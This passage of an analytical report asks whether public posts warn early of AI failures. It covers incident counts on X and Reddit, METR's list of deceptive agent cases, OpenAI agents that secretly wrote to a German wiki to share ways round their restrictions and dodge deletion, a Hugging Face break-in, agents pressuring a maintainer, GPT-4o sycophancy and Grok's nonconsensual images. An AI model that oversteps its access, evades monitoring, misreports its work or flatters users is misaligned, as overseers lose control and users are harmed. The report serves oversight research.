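### Why did the count grow fivefold?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of the period with the last 32.

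| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts kept by the first model | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

Neither chance nor a general increase in complaints about AI can explain a rise this large. False alarms probably can't either, if their share of the screened posts stayed constant. Even if all 65 early incidents had been false alarms, the same error rate would have produced only about 110 in the last 32 days, leaving more than 200 incidents unexplained.

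The study also includes a regression of the daily number of incidents on time, which gives a growth rate of about 47% a month. With the volume of scheming-related and negative posts held constant, the coefficient falls from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, which lowers the growth rate to about 27% a month. More discussion therefore accounts for only part of the growth.

Wider use of agents could explain much of the rest. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer usually scores 0 or 1, because the rule treats it as an ordinary error. An agent that deletes a folder is much more likely to score 5. Suppose that 2% of the screened posts about agents meet the standard, and almost none of those about chatbots do. If posts about agents grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the share that meets the standard would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, almost exactly the change on X, without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave.

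The dates fit this explanation. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and companies released several new models for coding and agent work over the following months. Users may also have given agents riskier jobs, which an expert quoted by Common Dreams expected to happen because of "hyperbolic marketing". The study doesn't measure exposure, such as how many tasks people gave agents, so it can't separate these causes from a change in the agents' behaviour.

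Greater attention could also have contributed to the increase. Comparing incidents with all negative posts controls for a general rise in complaints, but not for users becoming more willing to share screenshots of an agent's mistakes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and conclude only that the increase could reflect a greater tendency to scheme.

The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that it recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a short online summary, puts the July figure at 306 and the increase at 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June.

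The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a peak. July may have the highest count for a calendar month, but its rate of about ten incidents a day was the same as in the 32 days to March 12, which had 319 incidents. If the count had kept growing by 47% a month, it would have reached nearly 2,000 in July. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the number of reports fell by about half after March and then recovered.

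The halving of reports in spring and their doubling in July probably don't reflect equal changes in how dangerous agents were. Changes in use, new products and users' interest are at least as likely to explain them. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, repeats the observatory's caution that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry about the July figures, omits this caution. It describes the reports as "real-world incidents" without mentioning that they came from users' posts.

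### Half a million complaints on Reddit

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a much broader definition of harm. The researchers used a language model to screen about 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It flagged about 575,000 as describing harm from AI or serious distress about it. The model then extracted the main complaints and grouped them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing cost about $3,500 in total, so money is not a major obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

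Most of the posts have little to do with dangerous misbehaviour. User frustration is the largest category, at 45% of the flagged posts, followed by false or inaccurate answers (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post can belong to several categories. About 8,900 posts, or 1.6%, concern agents that took actions on their own or got stuck in endless loops. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

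More than 70% of the flagged posts concern harm to the person who wrote them, so Reddit is a good source for problems that people can see in their own lives. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 kinds of risk in a taxonomy compiled at MIT. Their categories fully covered 13, including privacy violations and fraud, and only partly covered eight, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

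Complaints about agents rose steeply in early 2026, at about the same time as incidents on X. Rowe and colleagues link this to the spread of OpenClaw and similar products, which supports the explanation that both increases came from wider use.

However, the way they chose the forums may have exaggerated the overall growth. They picked the 1,000 forums where AI harm made up the largest share of posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This favours forums where complaints had only recently become common over those where complaints had peaked in 2025 and died down. The sample would therefore tend to show complaints rising even if nothing had changed across Reddit as a whole.

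The study also excluded comments and any post shorter than 50 words. These exclusions suit a study of detailed experiences but would hamper early warning. The earthquake detector in Japan relied on posts of only a few words, and the first users to notice a broken chatbot may write just as briefly.

### Why a recall of 0.97 is probably too high

Rowe and colleagues tested their filter on 100 posts, 50 that the model had flagged and 50 that it had rejected. Two researchers checked the model's decisions and agreed with 35 of the 50 flags, for a precision of 0.70. They found that one of the 50 rejected posts did describe AI harm. The model had therefore flagged 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, which gives the published recall of 0.97.

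The flaw in this calculation is that half the sample had been flagged, compared with only a tenth of the full data. One mistake in 50 is a small number in the sample but a large one among more than five million rejected posts. To estimate recall for all the data, the two groups need their real sizes:

recall = *pF* / (*pF* + *mR*)

The model flagged 574,761 posts (*F*) with a precision of 0.70 (*p*), so it found about 402,000 relevant posts. It rejected 5,179,744 posts (*R*) but should have flagged 1/50 of them (*m* = 0.02), so it missed about 104,000. Its recall is therefore 402/(402 + 104), or about 0.8.

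Even the recall estimate of 0.8 is very uncertain, because it depends on a single missed post. With one relevant post among the 50 rejected posts read, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. If precision is exactly 0.70, that interval corresponds to recall between 0.42 and 0.99. Reading about 3,000 rejected posts instead would narrow the recall range to roughly 0.76 to 0.84, if 2% of them were again relevant.

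A recall of 0.8 would still be good enough to study common complaints, since hundreds of thousands of posts remain. Because precision is low, about 172,000 of the flagged posts probably don't describe AI harm as the study defines it. Rowe and colleagues accepted this to miss fewer relevant posts, and they expected the later sorting into categories to remove some of them.

The language model did better at other tasks. The researchers judged 93% of its summaries factual and 96% complete, again in samples of 100 posts. When it assigned posts to categories, 89% of its labels were correct. But before discussing their differences, the two researchers agreed on whether a label was correct only 72% of the time, partly because many posts are vague enough for careful readers to disagree about what happened.

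### From months to days?

Rowe and colleagues write that their method shortens the detection of harms "from months to days". Their best evidence is several sudden increases in posts by people grieving for an AI companion. The two largest came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller increases followed when Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with AI characters, introduced age restrictions and removed older models.

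In each of these cases, the company already knew when it had changed its own product, so the posts didn't reveal a hidden event. They did show within days how much the change hurt some users, which a product announcement wouldn't mention. That feedback is useful, but OpenAI hardly needed a monitoring system to notice it. The company temporarily restored GPT-4o after the backlash, a year before the researchers analysed the posts.

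The late analysis is another problem for the claim. Rowe and colleagues ran the language model in August 2026, on posts up to 19 months old, and derived their categories from the whole period. In August 2025 there was no category for grief over discontinued AI companions, so a live system would first have had to recognise that scattered complaints belonged together.

Neither the paper nor its appendices compare the dates of posts with the dates of official reports, news articles or database entries about the same incidents. "Months" refers mainly to how long experts take to revise their lists of AI risks, and "days" to how soon users' complaints appear on Reddit. The claim is plausible for discovering a new *kind* of complaint, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a particular failure months before anyone else did. To show that, the researchers would need to take incidents with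 known dates, find the earliest post about each, and determine when their system would have raised an alarm.

### Developers' reports and companies' own records

A third collection gathers complaints mainly from people who build software. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user-reported incidents, which its compilers call reports rather than verified events. *Reward hacking* usually means that an AI system scores well without doing the task properly, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. The compilers collected posts from GitHub (where developers report software faults), the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and X. A language model sorted them into 14 types of misbehaviour. The published set excludes posts from X and reports that the model classified with a confidence below 0.9.

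The title overstates how much reward hacking the data contain. Only 217 reports (6%) are labelled reward hacking, while 43% concern "overeagerness", when an agent does more than the user wanted. In an essay also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the compilers count overeagerness as part of the reward-hacking family and call on AI companies to act. Their campaign doesn't make the reports untrue, but readers who prefer the usual definition of reward hacking should rely on the separate categories, not the total.

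The model rated the harm in 121 of the reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Another 17% describe losses that took real effort to repair, and most of the rest were rated minor or negligible. Users don't report all mistakes equally often, so the 3.4% isn't the chance that an agent's mistake will be severe. If users reported one severe failure in ten but only one lesser failure in a thousand, the 121 severe reports would represent about 1,200 failures and the others about 3.5 million, so only about one failure in 2,900 would be severe.

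These reports could still be useful warnings. When a developer files a complaint on a product's public GitHub page, both the people who can fix the fault and other customers can read it. Such complaints often come from users who can tell an agent's mistake from their own. But confidentiality limits what users report. An employee whose company has lost a database, for example, may not be free to write about it.

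In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from documents published by AI companies, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR lists none as coming from users' posts.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains the two scales METR uses to rate each case. *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and *deception* covers the steps it took to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

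METR's evidence about each case is often better than a screenshot from an unknown user, especially when its staff have the full log. But readers can't tell from the collection which company's agents misbehave most. Of the 24 cases taken from company documents, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports and three from OpenAI's. That difference may only reflect how much each company discloses. METR also selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

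The five cases of more elaborate deception also show that users' posts can miss misbehaviour, because users can't report being misled if they don't notice it. One Reddit user described being told repeatedly that a system was "fully set up", then testing it and finding that it had never worked. Without that test, the user would not have written the post. The more convincingly agents misreport their work, the more of their failures will be visible only in logs, which companies hold and the public can't search.

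### What the collections can establish

The four collections were selected so differently that their combined total would be meaningless, though each is useful for some purposes.

| | Posts on X | Posts on Reddit | Developers' reports | Tests and company documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a behaviour occurs | Yes, if a transcript or public record supports the post | Yes for common complaints, though single posts are unverified | Probably, if many developers describe the same fault | Yes, with the best evidence |
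| A trend | In reports, not in how often agents misbehave | In reports, though the choice of forums favours growth | Only in the kinds of harm reported | No, too few and too selected |
| A rate per use | No | No | No | No |
| A warning in time | Possible but not measured | Shown only for reactions to product changes | Possible but not measured | No, it collects cases afterwards |

None of them can establish a failure rate, because they lack figures on exposure and unreported failures. AI companies could supply exposure figures from their own records, and a survey of users could estimate how many failures go unreported.

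The collections therefore support half of the earlier prediction about agents, that single detailed posts would reveal individual cases. The matplotlib episode is a clear example. The other half, that the number of posts wouldn't follow the rate of failures, remains untested because nobody has published an independent count of failures. The swings in the observatory's monthly figures are consistent with this half but don't prove it.

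There is even less evidence on speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that public posts could alert emergency responders within hours or minutes, while reports can take months to reach a database. But they did not measure lead times, and some of their incidents were already news. One concerned a lawsuit that Reuters had already reported, so the posts about it gave no early warning. The observatory's figures for July 2026 appeared in the press on August 29, four weeks after the month ended. Its staff may have noticed individual cases much sooner, but to show this, they would have to publish when each post appeared, when they recognised its importance and whom they told.

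## How much warning did public traces give in known AI failures?

Case histories with exact dates can show lead times, which the collections of users' posts lack. The best documented case is the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents in 2026, because the wiki's software kept a dated copy of almost every message. The agents started posting in May. In late August, outside researchers worked out what the messages were, and OpenAI confirmed the event in September, after Reuters reported it.

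### A wiki that hardly anyone read

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. People had edited it only 20 times in the decade before AI agents started using it, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three co-authors published that report on September 4, 2026. They believe OpenAI had given the agents timed questions to research online and allowed them to read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway and used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions.

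The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11 and first succeeded on DseWiki on May 24. A moderator noticed the new pages and began deleting them on June 2, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Activity rose sharply on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, one agent warned the others that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed them to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The edits stopped on June 22, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

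So a person had seen the trace within nine days. Willison calls the deleted material spam, and the moderator probably saw it that way too, but Reuters couldn't reach the wiki's operator to ask. If the moderator did suspect AI agents, they did so in June, and nobody else heard about it.

The number of edits was a very strong signal. At the wiki's previous rate, 13,000 edits would have taken 6,500 years. A detector like the one the US Geological Survey built for posts about earthquakes would have raised an alarm at once if someone had been running it on abandoned wikis. But a sudden burst of edits on such wikis is usually advertising.

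About half the accounts also had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story. Anyone can choose such a name, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The accounts wrote at superhuman speed about the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure data centres, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

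Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki by looking for something like it, not through a keyword alarm or a sudden rise in posts. After the attack on Hugging Face, they asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of sites agents might be able to write on. Its answers included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the names of particular wiki programs.

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. That figure covers all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 different names, though one agent could have used several.

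The evidence survived partly by luck, because DseWiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters even after someone deletes the page. The researchers could therefore reconstruct most of what the moderator had removed. On a site that kept no history, an ordinary clean-up would have destroyed the evidence months before anyone looked for it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on June 21, the day before the agents stopped. SiliconANGLE adds that these addresses belonged to OpenAI's network in San Francisco and that the visitors browsed as a person would. Visits came from 33 such addresses on June 26. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had found the messages and shut the agents down. The test might have been due to end on June 22 anyway, but the visits are hard to explain unless people at OpenAI had seen the wiki.

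It is less clear when senior staff learned of it. On September 4, two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. In a later statement, OpenAI confirmed the event but did not say when it had found out, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

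OpenAI passed up two obvious opportunities to mention the wiki in August. Its August 26 technical report on the Hugging Face attack left the wiki out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, covered only June 26 to July 13, when almost all the posts on the wiki were already old. The second opportunity was OpenAI's August 31 reply to questions from members of Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls that reply a cover-up because one question had asked about such cases.

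The reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. The footnote neither described nor counted them, as Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter. It hardly counts as the official report, because nobody could have learned from it that agents had posted on public websites. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by SiliconANGLE, is that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications.

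The official report therefore came between September 4 and 6, about 105 days after the first successful post and one to two weeks after the researchers' discovery. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but declined to say when, so regulators may have known before the researchers did.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. If June 21 was the first time anyone at OpenAI saw the wiki, the moderator noticed the activity 19 days before the company did. An e-mail to OpenAI asking why accounts named after it were flooding the site might have led the company to stop the agents before their busiest week.

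### Searching for the same names and phrases

Once people knew what the messages looked like, they quickly found more. Within hours of the report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he and other volunteers in the online group Swarmchasers soon had a list of at least 14 sites.

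Other investigators looked for identical strings of text or for work on the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six individuals and groups. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found at least 10. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above 10.

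Many of the traces were small. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Simple text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages about the Iowa question. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of requests by agents for one campus news address. The page recorded these requests automatically, and hardly anyone would think to read it.

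As of September 10, much of this remained unconfirmed. Axios reported that volunteers could read the messages on most of the new sites but couldn't tell which company had run the agents, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The agreement among the six investigations is weaker evidence than it seems, because several started from the same DseWiki data and could share the same mistake, such as treating a common phrase as evidence of one particular group of agents.

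Searching for known phrases also finds only agents that wrote in the same way. If two lists were independent, their overlap would help to estimate how many sites both had missed. With *n*₁ sites on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose 15 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 on Von Arx's list. The estimated total would be 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28 sites, two more than the 26 on the combined list. But investigators who use the same search terms tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out agents from other companies or on other tasks. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had "no idea how much is out there".

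A site's owner can provide stronger confirmation because it has records that outsiders can't see. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own investigation. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, it found that OpenAI's agents had attempted Wikipedia edits that never appeared publicly, so volunteers searching published pages could not have found them. It also found that the agents had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool. The foundation described other agents that took notes there as only "likely" OpenAI's.

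### Complaints about GPT-4o and Claude

By contrast, thousands of people could see two failures in 2025, and many complained straight away. In April, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to April 24 and 25. Users posted examples of absurd praise, and by April 27 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted on X that the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28.

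Public complaints appeared at most three days before the official report. Altman blamed the last couple of updates, so some complaints may have been about an earlier version, but nobody has systematically checked when the complaints were made.

OpenAI had reasons to doubt complaints of this kind. Its standard tests looked good, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check this, and it released the update. Flattery is hard to detect from users' reactions because many users enjoy it. Someone who posts that ChatGPT finally understands them may be describing the same fault as someone who complains that it praised a terrible business idea and posts a screenshot.

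The faults in the Claude models took much longer to explain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, traces them to three separate errors in the systems that run the models. The earliest began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. The other two followed on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

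Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. People say that a chatbot has got worse in most weeks, whether or not anything has changed. The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Let *f* be the share of requests that a fault affects and *k* how many times likelier a complaint is after a faulty answer than after a normal one. Then

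complaints relative to normal = 1 + *f*(*k* − 1)

share of complaints due to the fault = *fk* / (1 + *f*(*k* − 1)).

If *k* were 10, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would raise complaints by about 7% and account for only 7% of them. Normal daily variation could easily hide that increase. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. With the same *k*, complaints would have risen to 2.4 times the normal level, with two-thirds of them due to the error. The GPT-4o update reached nearly everyone at once, which helps explain why OpenAI acknowledged it within days.

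Anthropic saw a jump in negative reports on August 29 but didn't immediately connect it with the routine change made that day. The three errors had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Requests from the same user tended to return to the same wrong servers, so one customer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

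The early complaints may therefore have given less warning than their dates suggest. If the fault caused only about 7% of them, most users who complained in early August hadn't encountered it, although they were right that a fault existed. Many also suspected that Anthropic was weakening its models to save money, which the company denied. Users noticed that answers were worse but didn't know why, and Anthropic needed to know the cause to repair the fault.

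Counting reports of one specific symptom would probably have worked better than counting general complaints. People rarely report Thai characters in an English answer unless they have seen them, so even a few independent reports would stand out. This method couldn't have detected the routing error, however, because that error made answers worse without producing a distinctive symptom.

### Failures that outsiders couldn't read about

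The public could have noticed almost nothing before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to collusion.wiki, about 700 agents took part between July 9 and 13. They had coordinated through a file-sharing service inside OpenAI, where no outsider could read their messages. Hugging Face published a notice about the break-in on July 16, according to the first letter Representative Casar's office sent to OpenAI. Willison dates OpenAI's own discovery of the attack to July 19. The victim therefore disclosed the attack before the responsible company discovered it, but only after the attack had ended.

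OpenAI had earlier signs in its own systems. According to Casar's office, the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and OpenAI let the tests continue both times. State attorneys general (2026), citing press reports, also described an agent that had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal controls.

The wiki might have served as a public warning of the Hugging Face attack. Its busiest week began 23 days before the attack, and it showed that OpenAI's agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions. Von Arx, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. But people at OpenAI had apparently seen the wiki by June 21, and the company then let its tests continue through two security alerts. More information alone might not have changed that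 decision, though public pressure might have. Outsiders would have had to understand the posts, publish them and get a response within about three weeks. The researchers believe that a different group of agents carried out the attack. If so, stopping those on the wiki would not have been enough.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a less clear case, because the agents it was testing did contact the outside world. According to Casar's office, the institute revealed on August 4 that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions involving real external accounts and services. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer could have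 seen a suspicious code submission and insistent strangers, but only the institute had the information needed to connect them with an AI system in a government test.

Most misbehaviour in tests probably leaves even less for outsiders to find. Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (September 26, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months, many not yet public. Examples include escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitoring.

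That total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes so far are not known to have harmed anyone. In some tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic reported, for instance, that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many episodes. Some episodes did happen in the real world, but Mills's sources gave no figure for how many of those left a public trace.

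### The dates compared

The possible lead starts at the first public trace and the achieved lead at recognition.

| Case | First public trace | Recognition | Official report | Lead possible | Lead achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | May 24, 2026, after a first attempt on May 11 | Late August | September 4–6 | About 105 days | 1–2 weeks |
| Other sites with similar messages | May to July 2026 | From September 4 | None for most by September 10 | No end point yet | No end point yet |
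| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24–25, 2025 | Within days | April 27 at the latest | 3 days at most | 3 days at most |
| Claude quality faults | Early August 2025 | Worse answers in August, but not the causes | Short notices from about the end of August, full account on September 17 | 3–4 weeks to the first notice, 6 to the full account | Unclear |
| Hugging Face attack | July 16, 2026, in the victim's notice | Break-in known to the victim by July 16 | OpenAI's statement later in July | Days, after the attack had ended | Days, for the break-in only |
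| UK institute's tests | No identifiable trace known | None known | August 4, 2026 | Unknown | None known |
| Episodes under internal investigation | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | None for many | Unknown | Unknown |

The wiki messages could have given the longest warning of these cases, but nearly all of that time went unused because the only outsider known to have seen them at the time was deleting them. With GPT-4o, users understood the problem almost immediately, but so did OpenAI, so public posts could have given little extra warning. To give a long warning in practice, outsiders would have to identify a fault that the company can't see or won't admit. The wiki case came close to this between June 21 and September, when OpenAI apparently knew about the problem and anyone could read the messages.

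These cases can't show how often public traces give warning, because failures become well known partly because they leave public traces. Suppose 1,000 failures occur and only 100 leave a trace that outsiders could read. If the public eventually hears of 20% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900, it will know of 20 failures with a trace and 18 without. More than half of the known failures would have left a trace, compared with a tenth of all failures.

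The delays are subject to a similar bias. Researchers recognised the wiki messages after three months. Messages from the same spring that nobody has yet recognised already have a longer delay, but they can't be included in the average. The average delay among known cases will therefore be too short, just as incident databases undercount the most recent months. An unbiased estimate would have to start from the companies' internal lists. If OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders draw a random sample of the episodes that reached the open internet, researchers could check how many had left publicly readable traces, and when those traces became public.

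## Can public text expose deliberate misuse of AI?

Nobody planned for OpenAI's agents to fill a German wiki with messages, but people who misuse AI on purpose can plan what others will see. How much they hide depends on their goal. Someone who alters a woman's photograph to humiliate her needs people to see the result, as do the makers of deepfake scams and propaganda. People who break into networks, prepare frauds or work on weapons have reason to hide, because they are likely to fail if someone who could stop them notices.

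Visible misuse is therefore itself public evidence, although the first people to see it don't always recognise it. A woman knows at once that a stranger has altered her picture. But a deepfake scam works only on people who believe it, such as an Ohio man who reportedly authorised $20,000 in charges after seeing a fake Elton John. The people being impersonated are often better placed to warn others. In January 2026, as Atherton recounts, a London hospital trust warned of apparently AI-generated videos in which its clinicians endorsed weight-loss patches. Propaganda can be harder to recognise, because each item may look ordinary and only the pattern of accounts behind it reveals it.

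Most traces of concealed misuse are in private records. The AI company has the prompts, the target's security staff have the break-in logs, and the police have the complaint. A victim who has lost money may not know that AI was involved, and an AI company that sees suspicious requests may not know whether the attack worked. News-based records are skewed towards visible misuse. Atherton counts 22 synthetic-media scams and five cases of cyber misuse among the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026.

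### The Grok images, day by day

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making a sexualised fake of a real person used to require finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, creating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could instead reply to a woman's photograph with a request to Grok, and the chatbot would post the altered picture in the same thread.

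DW reports that Grok users gained an "edit image" button in late December 2025 and that many people then began to complain. *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI images, traces the trend to adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Other users then made the same requests about women who hadn't agreed to it. One complaint that Copyleaks links to was posted on December 30, judging by its ID number, which encodes the time of posting.

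On December 31, Copyleaks looked through Grok's public image page and counted roughly one such picture a minute. Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini that day, and interest rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

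On January 1, 2026, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, saw users asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini in a photograph she had posted the night before. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones. Reuters published her account the next day in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). Reuters also counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis within ten minutes on January 2. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly with seven.

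French ministers reported X to prosecutors and regulators on the same day, and India's IT ministry had also written to the company. These are the earliest actions by public authorities recorded here, and they came three days after the December 30 complaint and two days after Copyleaks' count. xAI had answered reports about sexualised images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". Grok's account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot generates such posts itself, so they are poor evidence of what the company knew.

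Regulators and X then acted in the following order:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacts X and demands an explanation by January 9 |
| 7 | Britain's data protection regulator reports that it has contacted X and xAI after receiving complaints |
| 8 | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
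| By the morning of 15 | X announces that it has stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothing |

Ofcom's dates come from Ofcom (2026), and the data regulator's come from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Taylor Wessing adds that users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on the morning of January 15. The European Commission also told X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026, according to Indicator.

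Public posts did reveal this misuse before any government spoke about it, but only by a few days, and X took nine days from that first dated complaint to impose its first restriction. Much earlier, in August 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project and others had warned that xAI's image generator was close to unleashing a torrent of such pictures, but the warning achieved nothing. It was based on what the product could do and didn't require reading users' posts.

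### Five outside counts

Outsiders could measure the abuse because Grok's posts were public, but they measured different things. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model classify 20,000 images. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a full day of Grok's posts, on January 5 and 6 according to TechSpot, for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results.

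| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Sexualised pictures of seemingly real women, with no sign of consent | About one a minute | 60 |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% of images | Not estimated |
| Oh | January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 24-hour count | 6,700 |
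| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million | 11,400 |

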